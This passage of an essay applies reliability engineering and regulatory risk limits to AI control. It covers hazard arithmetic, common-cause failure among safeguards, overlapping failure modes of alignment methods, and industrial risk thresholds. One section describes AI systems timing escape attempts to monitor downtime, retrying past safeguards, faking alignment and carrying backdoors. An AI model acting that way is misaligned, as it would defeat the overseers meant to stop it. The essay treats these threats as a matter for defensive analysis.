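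At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5% in a century, 63% in 1,000 years and over 99% in 5,000. Any constant hazard above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually, though it can take a very long time. This is the arithmetic behind Yampolskiy's assumption of endless use and the perfection barrier that Cappelen and colleagues describe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's extinction risk from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. Hardly anyone plans around that risk, even though it would also make a natural catastrophe certain eventually if it is constant.

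If the hazard falls fast enough, catastrophe may never happen. Suppose it is 1% a year for the first ten years and halves at the start of each later decade. The yearly hazards add up to 10% in the first decade, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third, and the total never exceeds 20%, however long the series continues. The chance of surviving forever is about e^(−0.2), or 82%. Nearly nine-tenths of the total risk falls within the first 30 years.

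Long-run survival is possible only if the hazards add up to a finite sum, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive for existential catastrophe. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) reports that statisticians who study human lifespans use the same rule. If the cumulative hazard stays finite, there is a positive probability that the event never happens. Statisticians sometimes call this probability the cure fraction.

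A hazard that falls too slowly does not meet this condition. If it is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero. But after a million years, that chance is still about 87%. Over the next few centuries, the size of the sum matters much more than whether it is finite.

The philosopher Toby Ord applies the same arithmetic to his idea of existential security, a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes the explanation in his book *The Precipice*. If humanity held the risk at 1% a century, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, it would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.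 Ord compares the total risk to a budget that humanity must spread over its whole future.

Ord thinks continued reduction may be easier than it sounds, because an institution founded once can lower the risk in many later centuries, and the supply of new dangerous technologies may run out. *What is existential security* adds that the risk need not fall forever if it is low enough. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

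Ord's hopes apply only partly to the control of AI. Developers can reuse a good safeguard, but new models may defeat it, and growing use raises the hazard even if the safeguard keeps working as well as before. If the number of runs doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in a decade. With everything else in the chain unchanged, halving the hazard over that decade would require the failure rate per run to fall about 2,000-fold.

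Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that stagnation isn't safe once dangerous technology exists. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard would stay above zero, so catastrophe would eventually be certain. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each risky level, but this helps only if more advanced technology eventually becomes safer and safety measures speed up along with the dangers. They also consider "transition risk", which comes from developing each new technology. If each one carries a fixed risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, speeding up leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping avoids the risk from all later technologies. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

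AI could pose both kinds of risk. If an existing system could escape control on any day, the risk depends on how long people operate the system, and an indefinite pause in development would not remove that risk. If the danger comes mainly from the first use of each more capable model, the risk depends more on the number of new models than on the number of years, and a pause would help.

People also don't know what the hazard is, and treating an average estimate as the true hazard exaggerates the long-run danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the hazard stays at 1% a year and a 50% chance that it is practically zero. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 50%, but using the average hazard of 0.5% in every year would give less than 1%. A reply in *The discount rate is not zero*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, similarly argues that if civilisation has even a 50% chance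 of reaching a stable, safe state, its expected lifespan is very long, so a pessimist about the far future has to be almost certain that it won't get there. This is a good response to the claim that small risks must accumulate until they destroy us, but it is not reassuring about the near future, because over ten years both calculations give a chance of catastrophe of just under 5%.

### When one cause defeats several safeguards

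Developers can try to lower the hazard by using several safeguards, but three that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together only one time in a million if their failures are independent, meaning that learning that one has failed doesn't change the chance that another has. Rausand says in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, that the usual concern in practice is positive dependence, where one item is more likely to fail if another has. The chance that both fail is then higher than the product of their separate chances.

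Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. They divide a component's failure rate into an independent part and a part with a common cause. If β is the fraction of failures with a common cause, a failure rate of λ splits into (1 − β)λ and βλ. The same split works for the probability q that a safeguard fails when people need it. In the simplest version, a common cause disables every safeguard at once, so for three of them the probability of total failure is approximately:

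P(all three fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)^3

With q at 1% and β at 5%, the common-cause term is 0.0005 and the independent term is less than 0.000001. All three safeguards therefore fail together about one time in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as if their failures were independent. That is still about one-twentieth as often as a single safeguard fails, but a fourth or fifth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that rate. Jones (2025), in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, states that no amount of redundancy can reduce the probability of total failure below the probability of a common-cause failure. With q still at 1%, the common-cause term would be as low as one in a million only if no more than one in 10,000 of a safeguard's failures had a common cause.

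Real values of β are far higher than that. Jones gives one-tenth as the typical share of failures with a common cause. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of β between 11% and 20% for equipment such as shutdown valves, fire dampers and gas detectors. An industry handbook from two years earlier had given 5% to 7%. At 20%, the three safeguards in the example would all fail about one time in 500. The suggested values are rough averages, because the installations differed greatly and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment.

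The method of looking for common causes carries over to AI monitors, though a figure for valves should not be applied to them directly. Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several failed together. Two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because solids have plugged the pipe they share, or because somebody calibrated both wrongly. Other coupling factors include the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. By this reasoning, two AI monitors built from the same base model are doubtful as independent safeguards, even if they run on separate computers. A monitor and a network block are a better pair, unless the same administrator account controls both. Jones recommends diverse technologies and manufacturers, physical separation, and no shared control or power.

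The beta-factor model is crude because it treats all the safeguards as alike and, in its simplest form, assumes that any common cause disables all of them. In practice a cause may disable two out of three, or disable them at different times. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a room where humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time. If staff test the detectors often enough, they can replace the first one that fails before the second does.

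### Which alignment methods would fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far this problem applies to methods for aligning AI. It starts with an example in which ten methods each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case using ten methods is no safer than using one.

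The paper then examines seven alignment methods and seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. One is that developers may refuse to use a method that makes their systems less capable. Another is an extreme or sudden rise in capability. A model may also deceive its trainers by pretending to be aligned, or collude with other models that are supposed to check it. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas. Some methods fail if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Finally, a model may generalise badly, behaving well in training but dangerously in new situations.

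| Method | How it works | Failure modes in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate outputs, and training favours the kind they rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates outputs using principles that people have written | The same five, plus collusion |
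| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as RLAIF |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system without goals of its own explains observations and answers questions | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
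| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined skill trains a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation add little to the cost of present training methods, but they share almost all their failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on such methods is very risky. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but competing companies are unlikely to accept their cost. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because debate could expose deception and representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. But every method in the table except Scientist AI, including these two, is vulnerable to bad generalisation.

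The analysis is useful as a list of possible common causes, but it can't provide a value for β because it doesn't estimate how likely each condition is, or how often a method would fail if the condition arose. Two methods might both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different models. Some classifications are also unsettled. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai describe the work as exploratory and highly uncertain.

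They also leave out monitoring and other measures that limit harm from an imperfectly aligned system. Their seven methods mainly reduce the number of dangerous attempts. If those methods fail together, attempts become more common, but a network block or a human reviewer may still stop them. The danger is greater if whatever makes the methods fail also defeats these control measures. For instance, a model that deceives its trainers might also deceive the reviewer.

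### Systems that choose when to act

Unlike a valve, which can't choose when to stick, an AI system that can observe its surroundings and plan could wait for a gap in its safeguards before trying to evade control. The chance that control fails during an attempt can then be much higher than the chance at a random moment.

Suppose a monitor works 99.9% of the time and is offline for about nine hours a year. If dangerous actions occur at random times, the monitor misses one in 1,000. If the AI can tell when the monitor is offline and acts only then, the monitor misses all of them, even though its average reliability is still 99.9%. Adding safeguards helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because even if they fail independently of one another, the AI can time its attempt to their failures. Three independent safeguards that are each offline 1% of the time are all offline together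 for about 32 seconds a year. The chance of an accident happening in those seconds is negligible, but they could be enough for an AI that knows when they come and can act within them.

The same problem arises with inputs. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model had a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it behave badly only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Even a combination of RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to make the model misbehave) did not reliably remove the backdoor. If the trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, the model would behave well 99.9999% of the time, but anyone who knew the trigger could still make it behave badly at will. The experiment does not show that models develop backdoors by themselves.

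Deceptive alignment would work similarly, with the model itself recognising the moment. In Dung and Mai's scenario, a model pretends to share human goals so that people deploy it or make it more capable, and it causes catastrophic harm only once nobody can stop it. Its good behaviour until then would be very little evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

Average reliability is therefore a good guide when attempts don't depend on the state of the safeguards, as with ordinary mistakes. If an adversary can freely choose the conditions in which it acts, reliability in the worst conditions matters instead. Most real cases probably fall between these extremes, because a system may not know which safeguards are offline, may mistake a trap for a real gap, and may be replaced if it waits too long. Operators can make gaps harder to exploit by varying the times of checks and hiding the state of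 the monitors.

An agent that can't recognise a gap in a safeguard may still find one by trying repeatedly. If the safeguard misses 1% of attempts, and each attempt is an independent trial, 69 attempts give the agent an even chance of success. An agent that learns from its failures would need fewer. The chance of success also depends heavily on how the operator responds to blocked attempts. If the operator shuts the agent down after the first one, the agent has a 1% chance of success. If the operator notices only one blocked attempt in ten, and shuts the agent down when that happens, the agent's chance of eventually succeeding is about 9%. If nobody ever notices, success is certain provided the agent can keep trying. Starting a fresh copy after each shutdown raises the risk further. If the operator does this and notices one blocked attempt in ten, the chance that at least one of the first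 ten agents succeeds is about 62%.

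## What probability of catastrophe is acceptable

Engineers can calculate how reliable control must be to keep the probability of catastrophe below a given limit, but people have to choose the limit. Regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have made such choices for decades, and their numbers are a natural starting point for AI.

### Limits in other industries

The limits are easy to misread because they use different units and protect different people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance on the design of large aircraft, gives a probability per flight hour. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses one person's yearly probability of death. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a consultation draft, uses the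 same yearly figures and adds a limit for accidents that kill many people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ties its goals to the risks people already face. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, confirms that NASA's contracts for carrying astronauts set a limit per mission.

| Field | Limit | Unit | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | About one in a billion | Per flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition | People aboard, in failures that kill two or more |
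| UK workers | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Per year | One worker |
| UK public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Per year | One member of the public |
| UK industrial sites | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 | Per year, for an accident that kills 50 or more | Everyone in reach of the site |
| UK nuclear sites | Unacceptable above 1 in 100,000, little further scrutiny below 1 in 10 million | Per year, for accidents that kill 100 or more | Everyone in reach of the site |
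| US reactors | 0.1% of the risk from other causes | Relative to existing risk | People living nearby |
| NASA crews | 1 in 270 | Per 210-day mission | The astronauts |

The aviation figure applies to each failure condition, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and regulators aimed to bring that below one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so they limited each to a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour. If all 100 were exactly at the limit, a fleet flying 100 million hours would have about ten fatal accidents. Setting a limit for each cause therefore requires knowing roughly how many causes there are, and nobody has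 a comparable count for AI.

The FAA lowers the allowed probability of a failure a hundredfold for each step up in severity. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that kills a few people once in 10 million, and one that destroys the aircraft, the most severe category, once in a billion. The scale has no category for human extinction because an aircraft fault can't cause it.

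The numbers are guidelines, and a design that meets them isn't necessarily safe enough. Engineers must also assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions. OpenAI's July 2026 tests relied mainly on one sandbox, so under that rule they would have needed another barrier if a breakout could have been catastrophic.

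Much of the difference between NASA's limit and the aviation figure comes from the unit. According to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*, NASA's limit of 1 in 270 covers a 210-day stay at the International Space Station, including launch and re-entry. Averaged over those 5,040 hours, it is about one in 1.4 million per hour, only seven times the one in 10 million that the aviation target allows for all of an aircraft's systems together. But most of the danger comes in the minutes of launch and re-entry. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* gives the space shuttle's figure as 1 in 90, for the death or permanent disability of at least one crew member. NASA later judged that both of its contractors, Boeing and SpaceX, met the 1 in 270 limit.

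The US reactor goals set limits relative to other risks. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit for reactor accidents is one in two million per year. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths in the area's population.

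A similar rule for extinction would compare the risk from AI with the risk from natural causes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk is below one in 870,000 a year, so AI could add at most a thousandth of that, or about one in 870 million a year. The NRC never intended its rule for this purpose, but applying it this way gives a limit far below one in a million without assigning a value to anyone's life.

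### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when risks are below the limit, British companies have a legal duty to make them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They must adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Actual death rates are therefore well below the limits. HSE gives the yearly death rate in construction in 1999/2000 as about 1 in 21,000, compared with a limit for workers of 1 in 1,000.

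HSE divides risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are the highest, and HSE would normally rule them out whatever their benefits. Broadly acceptable risks are the lowest, and people treat them as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks fall in between, and people put up with them because they want electricity, jobs or cheaper goods. ONR stresses that tolerating a risk is different from accepting it as it stands, because people tolerate a risk only while somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where possible. The ALARP duty applies in all three regions, though inspectors rarely spend time on the lowest.

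Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. Over 20 years, that is 0.1 expected deaths. A new valve that halves the risk would prevent 0.05 of them. For cost-benefit analysis, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the valve is worth £50,000. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it at £60,000. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to buy it at that price, though not at £5 million. The limit between those figures is a matter of judgement. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, tells assessors to take into account that many people could die at once.

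Most ALARP decisions don't involve such calculations. Inspectors first check whether the company follows good practice, meaning the precautions that regulators recognise as satisfying the law. For frontier AI, there is less good practice to rely on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its emerging safety practices often don't fit established risk management.

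The cost test can still require very large spending when the possible harm is extinction. A measure that lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths a year. At HSE's 2001 value, that is worth £8 billion a year, and under the gross disproportion test developers would have to spend more than that if necessary. They would not have to agree first on an acceptable level of risk, only to estimate how much the measure reduces the risk. Making that estimate is a serious difficulty, because it may not be possible to know such small probabilities.

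Under ALARP, an activity can still be unacceptable after its operator has done everything practicable. HSE considers a ban where no reasonable precaution could be trusted to work. Britain banned the manufacture and use of the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, making exposure very hard to control. HSE knows of few such cases, mostly because technology has made other hazards controllable.

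### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies, while societal risk concerns the chance that many people die in one event. A remote plant and one beside a housing estate may expose each neighbour to the same individual risk, but an explosion at the one beside the estate could kill hundreds.

Limits on individual risk are inadequate for extinction because they don't account for how many people are exposed. If the yearly chance of extinction is one in a million, each person's chance of dying that way is also one in a million, which is at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region. Yet with eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, all from the small chance that everyone dies at once.

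Under HSE's criterion for societal risk, an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its probability is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the case of Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable.

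Analysts extend such a criterion to other death tolls with an FN curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. In the simplest extension, the allowed frequency F falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths:

F(N) = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)

An accident that kills 500 people may then happen at most once in 50,000 years. One that kills eight billion may happen at most once in 800 billion years, which is more than 50 times the age of the universe. This limit is an annual probability of roughly one in a trillion.

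There are good reasons to doubt this number. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and the formula extends it from 50 deaths to 160 million times as many. Over that range, small changes in the rule make an enormous difference. If the allowed frequency fell only with the square root of the death toll, the limit for extinction would be about one in 63 million a year. If it fell with the square, to reflect people's particular dread of large disasters, the limit would be far below one in a trillion a year. British regulators already differ at much smaller scales. For 100 deaths, the formula allows one accident in 10,000 years, whereas ONR sets its upper limit for nuclear sites at one in 100,000 years.

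The Canvey Island decision was also a political judgement about particular installations that people could have closed or moved, so it didn't establish a general rule for how the acceptable probability should fall as the number of deaths rises. Extinction also differs in kind from other disasters because nobody would be left to rebuild, which is a reason for a stricter limit than one scaled in proportion to deaths. But one in a trillion is more than a million times smaller than the upper bound on natural extinction risk, so lowering the probability from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change humanity's prospects.

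The calculation does support the weaker conclusion that a developer can't justify an extinction risk by pointing to the limits for individuals, since even the square-root rule gives a limit 63 times stricter than one in a million. British regulators might not have caught that mistake, though. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, note that HSE defines its individual limits clearly but offers only guidance on societal risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks, which would include a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

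### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on extinction risk comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 its physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could become hot enough to ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air would lose it. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer, retells the story that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to leave the project if the probability of ignition was above three in a million. The essay contrasts his caution with the recklessness of AI companies. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence.

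The number may not be Compton's. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In her account, the calculated chance was slightly below three in a million and the project went on. But Compton gave no figure in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). He wrote that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists firmly concluded that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe later objected that there had never been a probability to calculate, because ignition was impossible. A 1946 Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also gave no probability. It gave a margin of safety, though it still called for further work.

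Compton's limit, if genuine, is less strict than it sounds. Three in a million for a single test is three times the yearly risk that HSE considers broadly acceptable for one person, and about 2.4 million times the yearly limit under the extended British criterion. Compton was also weighing the risk against the possibility of a Nazi bomb, but Germany had surrendered by the first test in July 1945, so that reason for taking any risk no longer applied.

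The physicist Max Tegmark and three MIT students revived the idea in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposing that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build highly capable AI ends with people losing control of it. Tegmark argued that companies should publish a calculated probability rather than rely on a feeling, and that agreement among them could create the political will for international safety rules. He estimated the probability at 90% or more.

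The proposal would at least force developers to state their assumptions openly, so others could challenge them. But Bethe could check every step using established physics, and there is no comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave. Tegmark's team studied games in which weaker models oversee stronger ones, and extrapolating from those games to the fate of humanity requires many uncertain assumptions. The probability is also not a constant, since better safeguards would change it. Losing control is not the same as extinction, so comparing its probability directly with three in a million would overstate the gap.

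### Zero, or the standards of other industries

Yampolskiy's view that no residual risk is small enough has some support in ordinary regulation. HSE recognises that society refuses some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. ONR expects nuclear operators to show the "practical elimination" of accidents that could cause large or early releases of radiation. There is also a moral case for accepting no risk, because most technological risks are bearable only when people can be compensated, repair the damage and learn from mistakes, which is impossible if no one survives.

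A limit of zero doesn't help us choose, however, when every option carries some risk. If a developer abandons a powerful model, a less careful rival may build one, or people may die of a disease that the model could have helped to cure. A limit of zero also gives us no reason to prefer a risk of one in a billion to one in ten, since both exceed it. ONR avoids this problem by setting a very strict limit that is still above zero. It defines practical elimination as either physical impossibility or extreme improbability, shown with high confidence.

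A less absolute position is that, for consistency, AI companies should face risk limits at least as strict as those in other industries. If an aircraft maker may accept only a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of a failure that destroys one aircraft, it is hard to see why an AI company should be allowed a far higher chance of killing everyone. MIRI's essay, written by an engineer, reports that well-run American oil and gas companies accept, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a single death from any one source. The engineer thinks a credible extinction risk in a mature industry would stop operations at once, while senior experts worked until they agreed on a much lower estimate.

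Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that setting a numerical risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has just measured is acceptable. But they advise against basing decisions on the threshold alone, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and a strict limit would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

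Other industries also set their limits from experience of what was achievable. The aviation target started from accident statistics, and HSE's from existing sites. An AI limit copied from them might be impossible to meet, as MIRI's engineer more or less concedes. He guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of ten to 100, and that massive investment in alignment would cut it by another factor of ten. Starting from 5%, that leaves a risk of at best one in 20,000, about 17 times Compton's limit. The standard could still be right, because an activity that can't meet a reasonable limit may be one that nobody should undertake, but adopting it would in practice amount to a ban for some time.

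### Benefits and the cost of delay

A limit on risk is incomplete if it ignores benefits, since nobody would fly if safety were all that mattered. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses how many years to use it before stopping for good.

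Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the added risk to everyone's lives. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should continue while

v < g / δ

Here g / δ is 10. Jones starts v at about 6, and it rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from additional consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1), v reaches 10 only after 40 years. By then people consume 55 times as much and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster (a coefficient of 2), v reaches 10 sooner, and society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

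A modest change in a parameter that economists still argue about therefore lowers the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%. In both cases people run a 1% risk every year until they stop, which is 100 times the British limit for a member of the public. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens lives, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

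The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops that point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something. Suppose a person can expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if all goes well. Developing it then lengthens her expected lifespan as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 97%. In many of Bostrom's models, however, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

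The case for haste is weaker if waiting makes the technology safer. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive should accept a year's delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Much of the disagreement about delay is over how many lives the technology would save and how much safer a year of work would make it.

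Beth Barnes, who heads METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, expects most people to reject the bargain. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that she told a podcast the benefits of having AI sooner do not justify "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. A delay postpones most of the benefits and loses only those that would have gone to people who die in the meantime.

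Regulators weigh the risks of delay. ONR considers whether stopping work at one nuclear site would raise the risk at another, and it may allow a temporary rise in risk to make a site much safer in the long run. But ONR does not accept a higher risk just because it will be brief, and it warns inspectors about operators who keep extending the period. Regulators should be similarly skeptical of a developer who promises that the dangerous phase of AI will be brief.

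### Consent and future generations

Calculations of total benefit also leave out whether people agreed to the risk. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and NASA's astronauts accept far more danger than either group. An extinction risk from AI falls on people who have never used it, including many in countries with no say over its developers.

Those people's interests also differ. On Bostrom's reasoning, an 80-year-old has little to lose from a gamble and perhaps centuries to gain. A healthy 20-year-old can wait, and Barnes thinks an AI catastrophe may be the largest threat to their life over the next few years. An average over the whole population would hide this conflict.

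Requiring everyone's individual consent would give each person a veto, which no society grants for power stations or airports. Societies usually make a public decision instead. Ministers answered to Parliament for the Canvey Island risk, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds for AI. But one country's regulator can't consent for the rest of the world, and a company's board has an even weaker claim to decide for others because it stands to profit.

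Public decisions can also differ widely from what the statistics alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activities, although the historical death rate was low and such licensing was normally reserved for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. People wanted a very high standard of care for the young, and they might reasonably want one for the survival of humanity, even if an economic model would justify a lower standard.

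Future generations can't take part in any such decision. HSE gives extra weight to hazards that could affect them or do irreversible harm, but has no agreed figure for that weight. How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if future lives count fully, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 argument for speed considers only people alive now. Both conclusions follow from their premises, so anyone setting a limit on extinction risk has to take a position on what we owe to people who may never exist.

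### Severity without evidence

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues against using a minute probability of enormous harm to justify almost any precaution, because the severity of an outcome reveals little about its likelihood. It recommends examining demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. One of its examples is the warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. The article says this possibility deserves serious investigation, but that the claim is extraordinary and needs evidence to match.

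This is sound advice about estimating probabilities. A scenario isn't more probable because it ends in extinction, and anyone can invent more scenarios that end that way. If regulators didn't have to consider how probable such scenarios are, they could justify banning almost any new technology.

The article's own example supports caution while the evidence is missing. Without waiting for proof that a bomb would ignite the air, the physicists of 1942 looked for proof that it wouldn't, and had it before the test. HSE similarly does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none. When scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer but can't be sure, HSE may assume that it does and require strict controls. Under this approach, developers of the most capable AI systems would have to show that a catastrophe is improbable. Sceptics could still ask for a plausible route to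 harm before this requirement applies, which would exclude the invented scenarios.

### Expert estimates and the limits

MIRI's engineer takes his estimate of the danger from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A version limited to the next 100 years had a median of 5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. All these figures predate the agents of 2026. As The Irish Times notes, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts remain divided on whether extinction is plausible.

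The 5% estimate is not directly comparable with a limit of one in a million a year, because the estimates cover the whole field over many decades, while the industrial limits apply to one site, one aircraft fault or one mission. Spread evenly over a century, 5% is about one in 2,000 a year, five times the British ceiling for a member of the public. The superforecasters' figure comes to about one in 20,000 a year, which is below that ceiling but still means around 400,000 expected deaths a year. It is also more than 3,000 times the one in 63 million that the square-root version of the societal criterion allows.

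Dividing the total risk among systems makes each one look safer. If 20 new models a year evenly split a risk of one in 2,000, each would carry a risk of one in 40,000, and every developer could claim to be within the limit for individuals while the total was five times that limit. Aviation regulators avoided this by setting a target for all of an aircraft's systems together and then dividing it among the possible causes of an accident. An equivalent for AI would be a limit on the risk from the whole field, with a share for each developer. MIRI's engineer knew of no major AI company that had published even an estimate of the residual risk from its own work.

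## Turning a risk limit into a requirement on control

Before an engineer can build to a limit such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year", somebody has to translate it into how often a stop order may fail, how quickly it must take effect, and the conditions in which it must work. People can easily leave out some of the assumptions when they do this.

### The parts of a threshold

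Some published thresholds are too vague to turn into a requirement on control. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches its High capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. No test result would clearly break this rule. Google made a similar pledge in 2018 to proceed with a risky AI application only where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, which Koessler and colleagues call a "very vague" risk threshold.

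A threshold that people can test has to state seven things. OpenAI's wording might look like this for cyberattacks, with invented figures:

| Part | Rewritten threshold |
|---|---|
| Harm | A cyberattack on infrastructure that would not have happened without the model |
| Severity | At least 100 deaths |
| Probability | The safeguards miss at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Unit of exposure | Serious attempts to use the model for such an attack |
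| Conditions | The model as released, with its usual tools, against skilled testers who have a month to look for gaps |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Consequence | No release; if the model is already public, the company withdraws it within a day, until outside testers confirm the repair |

If the testers get 20 attempts in 1,000 past the safeguards, the model fails. The figures may still be wrong. For instance, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 could be far too high if criminals make thousands of serious attempts a year. But a critic can now point this out and propose another number.

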